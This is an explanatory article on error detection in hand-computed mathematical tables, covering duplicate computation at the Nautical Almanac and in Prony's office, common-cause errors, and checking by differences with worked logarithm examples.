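# Error detection and checking methods in hand-computed mathematical tables

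## How tables were made and where errors entered

A mathematical table is a printed list of numbers calculated in advance so that people can look up a value instead of working it out. Navigators, astronomers, surveyors, engineers and insurers depended on such tables for several centuries, and people calculated most of them by hand until electronic machines took over. Until the 1940s, the word "computer" meant a person employed to calculate. A big table held hundreds of thousands of values, and users had no quick way to tell a wrong digit from a right one, so the makers had to find the mistakes before publication. Research results produced in bulk by AI systems pose a similar problem, because there are more of them than anyone can redo.

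### Reading a table

The number a user looks up is the argument, the value printed for it is the entry, and the fixed step from one argument to the next is the interval. The British table-maker J. C. P. Miller (1950), in *Checking by Differences—I*, printed a small example, the five-figure logarithms of the whole numbers from 10 to 30. Here are some of its lines:

| Argument | Entry (logarithm) |
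|---|---|
| 12 | 1.07918 |
| 13 | 1.11394 |
| 15 | 1.17609 |
| 17 | 1.23045 |
| 18 | 1.25527 |
| 19 | 1.27875 |
| 20 | 1.30103 |

The logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. To multiply 12 by 15, a user adds their logarithms, 1.07918 and 1.17609, to get 2.25527. The table gives 1.25527 as the logarithm of 18. The sum is greater by exactly 1, so the answer is ten times larger, or 180. Two-figure numbers are easier to multiply directly, but with seven-figure numbers this method replaces a long multiplication with one addition and three look-ups.

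The user has to estimate the value for an argument that falls between two lines. The midpoint of the entries for 12 and 13 is 1.09656, but the true logarithm of 12.5 is 1.09691, so an interval of 1 is much too wide at this end of the table. Narrower intervals improve the estimate but lengthen the table, which is one reason serious tables ran to hundreds of pages.

A wrong table entry could do real harm at sea. Navigators could find longitude by measuring the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, looking up the Greenwich time at which that angle was predicted, and comparing it with local time. The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so an entry wrong by a sixtieth of a degree put the Greenwich time out by about two minutes. The ship's calculated longitude was then wrong by half a degree, or about 30 nautical miles at the equator.

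### Rounding errors and blunders

Some differences between an entry and the true value come from rounding rather than mistakes. The logarithm of 19 is 1.2787536 to seven decimals. A five-figure table rounds this to 1.27875, which is too small by 0.36 of a unit in the last place. This rounding error is unavoidable, but it never exceeds half a unit if the entry is correctly rounded.

A blunder is a true mistake. Miller, who credits C. R. G. Cosens with the distinction in name, gives an example in which two digits are swapped, so that the logarithm of 19 reads 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. The entry is 18 units too low in the last decimal place, and any product calculated with it is about 0.04 percent too small.

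An end-figure error is a blunder of one or a few units in the last place. For example, the logarithm of 17 is 1.2304489, so the correct five-figure entry is 1.23045, but someone who drops the last two figures without rounding writes 1.23044. Few users would be affected, since one unit in the fifth place changes the resulting number by about one part in 43,000. The error is hard to find because the entry is off by 0.89 of a unit, while correct neighbouring entries may be off by as much as 0.5.

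### Four offices

Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal from 1765, designed the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly volume of predicted positions of the Sun, Moon and planets. The first edition was for 1767. *Tabulating the heavens* (Croarken, 2003) describes the small network of human computers who prepared the almanac between 1765 and 1809. They worked from home in different parts of the country, and a comparer checked their work.

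In France, the engineer Gaspard de Prony directed a far larger calculation, producing logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the new decimal division of the circle. The work ran from 1793 to around the middle of 1796, but the tables were never printed, according to Roegel (2011) in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*. Prony wrote of sixty or eighty computers and, many years later, of 150 to 200, but Roegel doubts, based on the salary lists, that there were ever more than 20 or 25. Roegel's figure looks right because every name in the manuscripts also appears on the payroll, and about sixteen people, each computing a plausible 100 values a day, could have computed 400,000 values twice in 500 working days.

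The *Almanac* moved to a central office in London in 1831. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's *Obituary Notices* (1953), L. J. Comrie, a New Zealander, joined this Nautical Almanac Office in 1925 and ran it from August 1930 to August 1936. He found a staff trained to work with logarithms, many of them retired members working from outside the office, and brought in commercial calculating and punched-card machines. Comrie said in the interview *From Pukekohe to the Nautical Almanac* that the office had a staff of 12.

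The Mathematical Tables Project opened in New York in 1938 as a relief scheme for the unemployed and lasted about ten years. At its peak it had about 450 staff, according to *Prehistory*, a history page from NIST, the US standards institute. Most of them knew little arithmetic. A small group of mathematicians under Gertrude Blanch broke the work into steps these workers could do, and used the project's few adding machines to verify results.

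### From formula to printed sheet

Take the entry for 19 again. Somebody first has to decide how to get it from numbers already known. One route starts from 19 × 19 = 361, which is 360 × (1 + 1/360), so that

log 19 = ½ [log 360 + log(1 + 1/360)].

Since 360 is 10 × 2² × 3², its logarithm follows from those of 2 and 3 and is 2.5563025. A short series, 0.4342945 × (1/360 − 1/(2 × 360²) + …), gives the logarithm of 1 + 1/360 as 0.0012047. The sum of the two is the logarithm of 361, or 19², so half of it, 1.2787536, is the logarithm of 19.

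A wrong formula or constant at this stage causes errors in many entries. If the value of log 3 on the planner's sheet is one unit too high in the fifth place, log 12 and log 19 will be one unit too high, log 18 two units and log 27 three, even if all the later additions are correct. Prony left the choice of formulas to a handful of mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre.

Working out every entry from scratch like this would have taken far too long. The usual way was to calculate a value here and there and fill the gaps by addition. From 18 to 19 the entries in Miller's table rise by 2348 units of the fifth place, and that rise then shrinks by 120. So a worksheet can start from 1.25527 and go on as follows:

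1.25527 + 0.02348 = 1.27875
0.02348 − 0.00120 = 0.02228
1.27875 + 0.02228 = 1.30103

Real worksheets had more columns, because the 120 changes too. De Mol and Durand-Richard (2016), in *Calculating Machines and numerical tables*, describe Prony's sheets, which had a hundred ruled lines. Trained calculators filled in the top line, and workers who needed only addition and subtraction filled in the other ninety-nine.

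Astronomical worksheets were harder to complete. Maskelyne sent out written rules and pre-printed forms that directed the computer to values in fourteen different books of tables, according to Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*. At each look-up, the computer could take the wrong line or write two digits in the wrong order. A mistake in one of the fourteen books could also pass into the *Almanac* even if nobody in the network did anything wrong. Signs were another source of error. In New York, where many of the human computers did not understand negative numbers, the planners used black and red pencils. Two numbers of the same color gave a result in that color, and anyone who met one of each handed the sheet to another group.

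The next step was the arithmetic, where the typical error was in carrying. The best small sample comes from *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an *Edinburgh Review* article by Dionysius Lardner about Charles Babbage's plan to calculate and print tables by machine. (Catalogues sometimes list it under Babbage.) Lardner examined nineteen errors found in Michael Taylor's logarithms of 1792 and attributed eighteen to carrying. For the sine of 4° 23′ 38″, for example, Taylor's table has 43107 instead of 43007.

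Some of the eighteen errors came from the same mistake, because an error in one line of a worksheet can affect later lines that build on it. One forgotten carry at 25° 5′ 4″ spoiled that entry and the next five. Counting each such run as one mistake, Lardner found six carries forgotten and six made where none was due. These errors had also got past whatever checks Taylor's tables went through, so they are poor evidence of how often a computer made a carrying mistake compared with, say, misreading a digit.

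Running additions also accumulate the rounding errors in the starting values, and after ninety-nine additions the last figures can be worthless. Computers therefore worked with guard figures, extra decimal places that they dropped at the final rounding stage. Roegel reports that a 1794 plan for Prony's sines called for 25 places in the calculation and 22 in print. In rounding, the last figure kept is raised if the first figure dropped is 5 or more. Forgetting to raise it produces the 1.23044 for 17 described above.

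Once the correct values had been computed, someone copied them from crowded worksheets onto clean pages for the printer, called the fair copy. A tired copyist might read a 1 as a 7, skip a line, or turn 1.27875 into 1.27857. Rechecking the arithmetic would not catch these errors, because the worksheets were still correct.

A compositor picks out a piece of metal type for every digit and can pick the wrong one or set it upside down. Of Taylor's nineteen errors, the only one unrelated to carrying was of this kind, a 6 in place of a 9. The printer then pulls a proof, a trial print that readers compare with the copy. Readers miss some errors, and when they do mark a correction, the compositor may make it wrongly or disturb the type next to it.

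Type could move even after the proofs were correct. In Adriaan Vlacq's ten-figure table of logarithms, published at Gouda in 1628, two successive entries end in 35875 and 10436 but should end in 35475 and 10836. The 8 and the 4, which sit one above the other, have changed places. Lardner supposed that the sticky ball used for inking had pulled out both pieces of type and that the pressmen had put them back in each other's places. This is a good guess, since someone copying along a line is unlikely to swap digits between lines. Lardner also proposed a way to test it, which was to look for copies printed before the accident, since these should have the correct figures.

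Later printers kept figures from coming loose by casting each page as a solid metal plate, called a stereotype. But any error left in the type before casting appeared in every copy until somebody noticed it and cut the figure out of the plate. Readers of Babbage's logarithm tables found eight errors after the plates were made.

A check can catch only the errors made before it takes place. Two computers may agree on a value that the compositor later gets wrong. Differencing, which means repeatedly subtracting successive entries and looking for a break in the pattern, works on worksheets, the fair copy and proofs, and doing it later covers more stages.

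| Stage | Typical mistake | Check aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and starting data | Wrong formula or constant | Second formula, or a known total |
| Worksheet | Wrong line looked up, digits transposed | Computing the value twice |
| Arithmetic | Slip in a carry | Computing twice; differencing |
| Rounding | Last figure not raised | Going back to the guard figures; comparison with a table to more places |
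| Fair copy | Misread or transposed digits | Reading against the worksheet; differencing the copy |
| Type | Wrong or inverted digit | Reading the proof against the copy |
| Proof | Error missed, or correction botched | Second reading, by different readers |
| Plate | Error cast into the metal | Reading a proof taken from the plate |
| Printed sheet | Type displaced during printing | Printing from plates; comparison with older tables |

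## Computing every value twice

The obvious way to catch a slip on a worksheet is to give the same work to a second person and compare the answers. Both the *Nautical Almanac* and Prony's office built their routines around this method, called duplicate computation. It at least doubles the cost, and it misses an error when both people make the same one, which table-makers found sometimes happened.

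### Maskelyne's computers and comparers

Maskelyne gave each month of the *Almanac* to two computers, who worked at home from the same written rules. Mary Croarken described the routine in a 2005 talk to the Computer Conservation Society. One value took up to twelve look-ups in other tables and fourteen arithmetical operations, mostly on eight-figure numbers written in sixtieths, as astronomers write angles. Some computers finished a month's tables in three or four weeks, and others took three or four months. The computers posted their handwritten sheets to Greenwich, and Maskelyne sent both sets to the comparer.

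Where the two sets differed, at least one was wrong, but the difference did not show which. The comparer had to determine the correct value and write back to the computers with corrections. He also calculated some typical values himself to guard against systematic errors, which run through a whole table. Two computers who follow the same faulty rule will agree on every line, so comparing their sheets will not reveal the error.

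For the Moon's position, one computer calculated the noon value for each day and the other, the "anti-computer", calculated the midnight value, so nobody calculated these positions twice. The comparer merged the two lists into a single series and differenced it six times. If one person's values were all one unit too high, the merged series would zigzag, and the size of the zigzag would double with every differencing after the first, reaching 32 units in the sixth differences. The tables went back to the computers only after the comparer was satisfied. The computers then filled in the Moon's position for every three hours and worked out its distances from the Sun and stars. An error in a position would have carried into every distance calculated from it.

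By the early nineteenth century, after wartime inflation, the Board of Longitude (the public body that funded the *Almanac*) paid a computer £225 and a comparer £250 for a full year's tables, according to Colonial Williamsburg's *The story of Mary Edwards*. Two computers and a comparer cost £700, a little over three times as much as computing the tables once.

In 1770 the comparer Malachy Hitchins noticed that the tables from two computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, were much too similar. They had been copying each other's work. Both lived in London, moved in the same circle and went to the same coffee house. Maskelyne dismissed them and demanded payment for the extra work they had caused Hitchins. From then on he tried to pair computers who lived far apart. According to Croarken's talk to the Computer Conservation Society, this is why the network stretched from Cornwall to the north-east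 of England.

Similarity gave them away, even though two correct tables ought to be identical. Croarken does not say what Hitchins saw. Presumably he noticed either the same slip in both sets or a lack of ordinary disagreements, since two people working alone for a month will differ somewhere, if only in a last figure. Copying makes two sets agree more closely than independent work would, and a less suspicious comparer might have been pleased to have so little to correct.

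Distance kept the computers apart, but Maskelyne still could not be sure who was doing the sums. John Edwards, a clergyman in Ludlow, joined the network in 1773. After he died in 1784, it emerged that his wife Mary had been doing nearly all his work. Maskelyne kept sending it to her, and the account books show no gap in the payments. Her daughters later helped too. There is no sign that the tables suffered, and Mary Edwards was evidently very good at computing them. Colonial Williamsburg reports that after Hitchins died in 1809, she computed six months of tables for each almanac and compared six months. If those were different halves of the year, she never had to check her own figures.

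During Maskelyne's lifetime the *Almanac* had an excellent reputation for accuracy. Repetition explains only part of this, since he also trained his computers closely and they differenced their own tables before posting them. *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the work seems to have suffered after he died in 1811. The Board still employed computers and comparers, so dividing the work between them was probably not enough on its own to keep errors down.

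### Prony's two sections

Prony organised his computers on the model of Adam Smith's pin factory, in which each worker does one small part of the job. The first group, made up of mathematicians, chose the formulas and decided such things as how many digits to carry. The second group, made up of trained calculators, started each sheet and checked it when it came back. The third and largest group did the adding and subtracting.

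The astronomer Jérôme Lalande wrote in 1795 that fifteen computers produced 600 results a day. One of them, Louis Saget, claimed 200 logarithms a day in a letter asking for a raise. Lardner adds, without giving figures, that the computers who made the fewest errors were those who understood nothing beyond addition. This could be true, since a person who sees where a column is heading may be tempted to write down the expected number instead of working it out.

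Roegel finds that the second and third groups each had two sections, which did the same work separately. They left two complete manuscripts of seventeen large volumes each, neither copied from the other. The first group probably was not split this way. It supplied two different formulas for some tables, and someone may have computed the fundamental values twice, but Roegel is not sure how far this duplication went.

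So the duplication was most thorough for the simple additions and least certain for the formulas, where a mistake would spread furthest. In the earlier example, the planner's value for log 3 is one unit too high in the fifth place. If both sections receive that value, both will write 1.25529 as the logarithm of 18 instead of 1.25527. Both have added correctly, so comparing their results does not reveal the error.

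The manuscripts still contained errors after double calculation. Roegel discusses errors in the sines and in the logarithms of sines and tangents, and the French army's geographical service later made corrections to the logarithms of numbers. An error could have survived because two people made the same mistake, or because someone overlooked a disagreement between their results or corrected it wrongly.

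### The star χ Cephei

Lardner retells a clearer case from the astronomer Francis Baily. The Astronomical Society in London had published a star catalogue. Two people had computed the positions separately, and William Stratford, who later ran the *Nautical Almanac*, had compared and examined the results with great care.

Baily later went through the catalogue, recalculating part of it, and found an error in the right ascension of χ Cephei, a star in the northern constellation Cepheus. Right ascension is the sky's counterpart of longitude on Earth. The two computers had arrived at the same wrong value, so Stratford had seen no discrepancy and had let it through.

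Baily suspected an error and calculated the position again, but got the same wrong number. He didn't notice that he had made the same mistake as the other two people who had calculated it until he went over his work a second time, and then only by accident.

Lardner does not say what the mistake was, but Baily found on his second attempt that he had carried out a step incorrectly. If the formula or the data had been wrong, he would have reached the wrong value again. The step was presumably easy to get wrong, perhaps because of a confusing sign or a similar line next to the right one in a table, and three careful people made the same mistake. Baily himself may instead have had the printed value in front of him and relaxed when his own work matched it.

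Baily recalculated the position of χ Cephei because other evidence had already disagreed with the catalogue. If he had only wanted to confirm the printed value, his first result would have done so, and three matching calculations would have supported a wrong position.

Lardner also reports, in less detail, that Stratford had more than once seen two computers agree on a wrong number, and that Prony had many times found three or more computers returning the same wrong result after working separately. Lardner gives no count or example from Prony's office, and he was writing in support of Babbage's calculating machine, so he had a reason to make human checking look bad. The χ Cephei story is better evidence because Baily published it himself in the Society's *Memoirs* and it includes his own mistake.

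A common-cause error is a wrong result that two workers both reach because of something they share. Keach and Robbins shared each other's papers, while two people working from the same planner's sheet may share a bad constant. An omission from the sheet can also cause such an error. If the instructions leave out the rule for rounding, two computers who follow them exactly will both write 1.23044 for the logarithm of 17 instead of 1.23045.

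### How many errors pass a comparison

Suppose, using invented but reasonable figures, that a table has 100,000 entries and each computer gets one entry in 500 wrong. Each computer then makes about 200 errors.

If the errors are independent, the second computer will also be wrong in one out of 500 of the 200 entries that the first got wrong, or 0.4 of an entry on average. Even when both are wrong, their values usually differ. If the wrong values coincide one time in ten, the expected number of errors that pass the comparison is 0.04 per table, or one in every 25 tables of this size.

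Now suppose that 5 percent of the 200 errors have a common cause and that both computers make them. All 10 of these errors go undetected, which is 250 times as many as before, although neither computer is any more careless.

In general, let N be the number of entries, p the chance that a computer gets an entry wrong, q the chance that two unrelated wrong values coincide, and c the share of errors with a common cause. The number that pass is then roughly

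N × p × (c + p × q).

With these figures, p × q is only 0.0002, so c far exceeds it if just one error in a hundred has a common cause.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Errors that pass, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| 1 percent | about 2 |
| 5 percent | about 10 |
| 20 percent | about 40 |

The value of one in ten for q is a guess, but probably not too low. A seven-figure entry can have a single wrong digit in 63 ways, so if all of them were equally likely, two such errors would coincide one time in 63. Real errors coincide more often, because some mistakes are more common than others. For example, two people who forget the same carry will get the same wrong number. Even if q were one in two, only 0.2 independent errors would pass on average.

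More careful computers help only to a limited extent. If each makes half as many errors, the independent errors that pass the check fall to a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.01. But common-cause errors fall only by half, from ten to five, assuming they remain 5 percent of the total.

The comparer has no good way to measure c from his own work. If each computer makes 200 errors, he would find about 400 disagreements if the errors were fully independent and about 380 if ten were shared. He would have no reason to think 380 was too few, because he does not know in advance how many mistakes his computers make. He needs some other check to find the ten shared errors.

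The same arithmetic applies to Lardner's report about Prony. Suppose three people had computed every one of Prony's 400,000 or so values, at the same rates of error and coincidence. The expected number of wrong values on which all three agreed would be about 0.00003. Even if the error rate were ten times higher, with one entry in 50 wrong, the expected number would be only 0.03. So if Prony saw even a few such agreements, his computers' errors were almost certainly not independent. A third or fourth computer whose errors had the same cause would have added very little to the check.

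### The argument over repetition

Table-makers disagreed about how good a check this was. Despite the cases he had collected, Lardner called separate computation the "most certain and effectual check" on errors of calculation, though he thought it stronger when the computers used different methods. A century later, Comrie's office regarded repetition as the poorest check of all and relied on differencing instead. Croarken also accepts that repeating a calculation is not the most efficient or effective way to find errors, but points out that it worked well for Maskelyne.

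One objection to repetition is that a second computation costs as much as the first, whereas differencing needs only subtraction. The other is that a person who repeats a calculation by the same method is exposed to the same errors. This applies even more to someone checking their own work, who may misread a badly written 7 the same way both times. Baily's first attempt at χ Cephei is a clear example.

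People went on computing values twice because differencing works only when neighbouring entries follow a smooth pattern, as they do in a table of logarithms. A star's position in a catalogue can't be predicted from the positions of the stars listed next to it, so nobody could have found the error in χ Cephei by subtracting it from the entries on either side. Differencing also fails for a table of the prime factors of whole numbers, where 96 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 and 97 is prime, and for a single constant, such as the value of log 3 on a planner's sheet, which has no neighbouring entries.

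Repetition also works well for finding small errors. If one computer writes 1.23044 and the other 1.23045, the comparer sees the mismatch at once. Rounding errors can hide a mistake this small from someone differencing the column.

Computing every value twice works extremely well against random slips. In the example above, a comparison misses, on average, only 0.04 of an error out of the 200 independent errors. Comrie's office was probably right about the tables that made up most of its work, where differencing took less work and did not depend on a second person avoiding the first one's mistakes. But the claim goes too far as a general ranking of checks, because when values had no smooth pattern, the only practical check was often to compute them again.

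### Making the second computation more independent

An independent recomputation is done by a different worker and, ideally, with a different method and different data. Independence is a matter of degree, and each difference between the two computations removes some of the causes that could produce the same error in both.

Changing the method does the most in many cases. The earlier route to the logarithm of 19 adds in log 3. If log 3 is one unit too high in the fifth place, this route gives 1.27876, and a second computer who follows it will agree. Another route starts from 19 × 21 = 399, which is 400 × (1 − 1/400), so that

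log 19 = log 400 + log(1 − 1/400) − log 21.

Here the computer subtracts log 3, which comes in through 21 = 3 × 7, so the same faulty constant makes the answer too low, 1.27874. The two results differ by two units, which tells the comparer that something is wrong even though both workers used the faulty value and made no mistakes of their own. Using a new method also means that the second worker is prone to different mistakes. Someone who computed χ Cephei by a different formula would probably not have gone wrong at the same step.

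Changing the formula will not expose an error in a constant, though, if both formulas use the constant in the same way. The second computer then needs different data. Maskelyne sent his computers the books they were to use, so a misprint in one could mislead both members of a pair. Giving them books by different authors would have helped only if neither author had copied from the other, and makers of logarithm tables copied a great deal.

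The second worker should also not see the first result. Keach and Robbins broke this rule deliberately, but honest workers can easily break it too. Someone who knows the expected answer will look for a mistake when their own answer differs and stop looking when it matches, so they tend to miss errors that produce the expected answer. A comparer who sends a doubtful line back can avoid this by asking for a fresh calculation without giving either value. Maskelyne's comparers wrote back with corrections, which was quicker, but a computer who has already seen the correction is a weak check on the comparer.

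Using a new method and new data for every entry would have taken far more work than plain duplication, because someone has to plan the second calculation as well as carry it out. Maskelyne's comparers made a sensible compromise by calculating a few values of their own. This check works better the more entries an error affects. Suppose the comparer picks one entry in a hundred at random and calculates it by an independent method. If a faulty rule has spoiled 300 entries, he has about a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of them, but he has a 99 percent chance of missing an error in a single entry, such as the one for χ Cephei.

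## Checking by differences

Differencing tests every entry in a column, whereas a spot check of one entry in a hundred will usually miss a single bad entry. A human computer subtracts each entry from the next, then does the same with the differences, and repeats this until the numbers are small. If the entries follow a smooth curve at a fixed interval, the differences also change smoothly. A blunder breaks the pattern, and the computer can work out from the break which entry is wrong and by how much.

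### Difference tables

The cubes of the whole numbers make a simple example. In the table below, each difference is the number to its left minus the number above that one. (Table-makers usually wrote a difference half a line higher, level with the gap between the two numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Argument | Cube | 1st difference | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | | |
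| 2 | 8 | 7 | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 19 | 12 | | |
| 4 | 64 | 37 | 18 | 6 | |
| 5 | 125 | 61 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 343 | 127 | 36 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 512 | 169 | 42 | 6 | 0 |

The third differences of the cubes are all 6, because each round of subtraction removes the highest power. The difference between (x + 1)³ and x³ is 3x² + 3x + 1, which has no cube. The next round removes the square, and the one after that leaves a constant. Herbert Rice, who worked in the office that produced the American almanac, gives the general rule in *The Theory and Practice of Interpolation* (1899). If the highest term of a polynomial is axⁿ and the interval is w, every nth difference equals a × n! × wⁿ, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For the cubes this is 1 × 3! × 1³ = 6.

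A logarithm is not a polynomial, so its differences never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch they behave in nearly the same way. Here is the start of Miller's five-figure table, with the differences in units of the fifth decimal place:

| Argument | Logarithm | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00000 | | | | | | |
| 11 | 1.04139 | 4139 | | | | | |
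| 12 | 1.07918 | 3779 | −360 | | | | |
| 13 | 1.11394 | 3476 | −303 | 57 | | | |
| 14 | 1.14613 | 3219 | −257 | 46 | −11 | | |
| 15 | 1.17609 | 2996 | −223 | 34 | −12 | −1 | |
| 16 | 1.20412 | 2803 | −193 | 30 | −4 | 8 | 9 |
| 17 | 1.23045 | 2633 | −170 | 23 | −7 | −3 | −11 |
| 18 | 1.25527 | 2482 | −151 | 19 | −4 | 3 | 6 |
| 19 | 1.27875 | 2348 | −134 | 17 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 20 | 1.30103 | 2228 | −120 | 14 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

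The differences shrink quickly in the early columns. An nth difference is roughly wⁿ times the function's nth derivative, where w is the interval. For the logarithm of x, the nth difference is therefore about (n − 1)w/x times the size of the one before, from the second difference onward. Near x = 15, with an interval of 1, the first three ratios are about 1/15, 2/15 and 3/15, so the sizes fall from about 2900 to 193, 26 and 5. The sixth difference should be less than half a unit, but the sixth differences in the table are 9, −11 and 6, with no regular pattern of signs.

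These irregular numbers come from rounding. Each entry is the true value plus a rounding error, so the table's differences are the differences of the true values plus those of the errors. Rice demonstrated this with the fourth powers of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and so on, rounded to two decimals. The true fourth differences are all 0.0024, but those of the rounded table are 0.04, −0.05, 0.05, −0.04 and 0.05. He then took the fourth differences of the rounding errors alone and got 0.0376, −0.0524, 0.0476, −0.0424 and 0.0476. Subtracting these from the rounded table's differences leaves 0.0024 every time.

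Rounding errors vary irregularly between entries, so their differences grow as those of the smooth function shrink. In Miller's table, the true tenth differences are less than a tenth of a unit, but rounding has produced values as large as 153. A human computer therefore keeps taking differences until the signs stop following a regular pattern. After that, everything in the column comes from rounding errors or blunders.

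### The pattern left by one blunder

Suppose that one entry is wrong by e and all the others are right. The error can be differenced on its own, as if it were a table of zeros with a single e in it:

| Line | Error in entry | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad entry | e | e | e | e | e | e |
| 1 below | 0 | −e | −2e | −3e | −4e | −5e |
| 2 below | 0 | 0 | e | 3e | 6e | 10e |
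| 3 below | 0 | 0 | 0 | −e | −4e | −10e |
| 4 below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | e | 5e |
| 5 below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −e |

Differencing multiplies a blunder in a single entry by the binomial coefficients with alternating signs, which for fifth differences are the coefficients of (a − b)⁵ when multiplied out. The largest multiplier is 6 in the fourth differences, 20 in the sixth and 70 in the eighth. This magnifies the blunder and spreads it over several lines in a pattern that is easy to recognise.

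Rice gives a table of cubes that lists the cube of 6 as 206 instead of 216. The fourth differences, which should all be zero, are 0, −10, 40, −60, 40, −10. Dividing the last five by 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 respectively gives −10 each time, so one entry is 10 too low. In the layout used here, the first nonzero fourth difference is on the same line as the wrong entry.

### Miller's example

In Miller's example, someone has swapped two digits in the logarithm of 19, so that it reads 1.27857 instead of 1.27875. Miller's worked table starts at 16. Starting at 14 brings in the whole of the pattern:

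| Argument | Logarithm | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.14613 | | | | | |
| 15 | 1.17609 | 2996 | | | | |
| 16 | 1.20412 | 2803 | −193 | | | |
| 17 | 1.23045 | 2633 | −170 | 23 | | |
| 18 | 1.25527 | 2482 | −151 | 19 | −4 | |
| 19 | 1.27857 | 2330 | −152 | −1 | −20 | −16 |
| 20 | 1.30103 | 2246 | −84 | 68 | 69 | 89 |
| 21 | 1.32222 | 2119 | −127 | −43 | −111 | −180 |
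| 22 | 1.34242 | 2020 | −99 | 28 | 71 | 182 |
| 23 | 1.36173 | 1931 | −89 | 10 | −18 | −89 |
| 24 | 1.38021 | 1848 | −83 | 6 | −4 | 14 |

Nothing looks wrong in the column of logarithms, and the first differences still fall steadily, but the second differences are visibly uneven. The fifth differences include −180 and 182, while those of a correct table are no larger than 8.

To find the correction C, Miller takes three neighbouring fifth differences, −180, 182 and −89. Their multipliers are 10, 10 and 5, ignoring signs, so

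(10 + 10 + 5)C = 180 + 182 + 89
25C = 451
C = 18, to the nearest unit.

The disturbance begins with a negative number, −16, so the entry is too low. Adding 18 to 1.27857 gives 1.27875, the correct value.

Rounding has slightly altered each difference, so Miller adds three of them instead of using one, which reduces its effect. He then repeats the estimate at a higher order. The seventh difference centred on the same place is −633 and its multiplier is 35, which gives 18.09. Two orders that agree on the correction are good evidence that the logarithm's own differences have become too small to affect the estimate.

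The size of the correction, 18, also suggests that two adjacent digits were swapped, because such a swap always changes a number by a multiple of 9. But a correction found from differences is still an estimate. In one of Rice's examples, a four-figure table gives the logarithm of 60 as 1.7787 instead of 1.7782. A correction of 6 units in the last place smooths the differences nearly as well as the right one of 5, because the true value, 1.77815, lies almost exactly between 1.7781 and 1.7782. Rice advises using the differences to find the bad entry, then computing it again if the data are available.

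### Telling blunders from rounding errors

A blunder of 18 units is easy to find, but one of 2 or 3 units may produce differences no larger than rounding would. Miller starts with the largest difference that rounding alone can cause. The worst possible arrangement is a run of entries that are alternately half a unit too high and half a unit too low. The first differences of these errors are 1 unit in size, the second are 2, the third are 4, and so on. For differences of order p, the limit is

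L = 2^(p−1).

A sixth difference above 32 therefore proves that there is a blunder, provided that the true sixth differences are negligible.

A small blunder may leave every difference within L if nearby rounding errors offset it. In a fourth difference, the error e in the middle entry is multiplied by 6, the errors on either side by −4, and the outer two by 1. For a positive e, detection is hardest when the two neighbours are half a unit too high and the outer two are half a unit too low. The fourth difference is then in error by 6e − 4 − 1, or 6e − 5, which exceeds the limit of 8 only if e is greater than 13/6, or about 2.17 units. For an even order p, where B is the largest binomial coefficient, the same reasoning gives 2^p/B − ½ as the largest blunder that can go undetected.

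In practice L is too high, because rounding errors almost never combine to reach it. Comrie, who had examined a great many tables, used that experience to set lower limits that only about one difference in 100 exceeds through rounding alone. The last column below repeats the worst-case calculation with his limits in place of L.

| Order of difference | Certain limit L | Comrie's limit | Largest blunder that can pass L | Largest that can pass Comrie's limit |
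|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 8 | 6 | 2.17 units | 1.83 units |
| 6th | 32 | 22 | 2.70 units | 2.20 units |
| 8th | 128 | 80 | 3.16 units | 2.47 units |

Comrie's figures agree well with probability theory. If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −½ and +½, the standard deviation is about 2.4 units for fourth differences, 8.8 for sixth and 32.7 for eighth. His limits are all close to two and a half times these values, and in a normal distribution about one value in 80 lies further than that from the mean. In *Grundsätzliche Problemen über Abrundungsfehler*, van Wijngaarden (1950) sets out a theory of rounding errors that he had developed with W. L. Scheen. Miller reports that they put the one-percent limit for tenth differences at 303, compared with Comrie's 300.

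The limits also show that once the true differences have become negligible, each further order of differencing makes a small blunder a little harder to find. The eighth differences magnify a blunder 70 times, compared with six times for the fourth, but rounding errors grow slightly faster.

Even with a false alarm rate of one in 100, a table of 100,000 entries will produce about 1,000 suspicious differences. For each one, the maker of a new table can use the guard figures to check whether the actual rounding errors add up to the observed difference. Someone checking a printed table has no guard figures, and recomputing all the doubtful entries may take too long. In that case, Miller suggests using L and claiming only what it supports, such as that the table contains no isolated end-figure error of 3.2 units or more.

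A better plan is to difference the values before rounding them. With one guard figure, the largest blunder that can pass the sixth-difference limit is 2.7 units of the guard place, or about a quarter of a unit in the printed table. This tests the calculation much more strictly, but it cannot catch a mistake in the later rounding.

### Differencing at the Nautical Almanac Office

Differencing was an old method by Comrie's time, since Maskelyne's comparers had taken sixth differences of the Moon's positions in the eighteenth century. Yet the computer scientist Maurice Wilkes found that Babbage and his contemporaries rarely used differences beyond the first to check a table. Wilkes (1991), in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines*, argues that differencing would have exposed all the errors found by comparing Michael Taylor's logarithms with the French tables. He says his colleagues in the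 1930s could often have spotted the errors by taking first differences in their heads.

One example supporting his claim is the blunder at 4° 23′ 38″, where Taylor's table has 43107 instead of 43007. Successive entries there should rise by about 274 units of the seventh decimal place. If the neighbouring entries are right, the blunder makes the rise 374 on one line and 174 on the next.

The labour of differencing probably put many people off. Taking a table of 100,000 entries to fifth differences requires about half a million subtractions, and a slip in any of them can look like an error in the table. D. H. Sadler recalls in *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office* that the office sent out routine work, such as differencing the final figures, at a piece rate of a penny for 100 figures.

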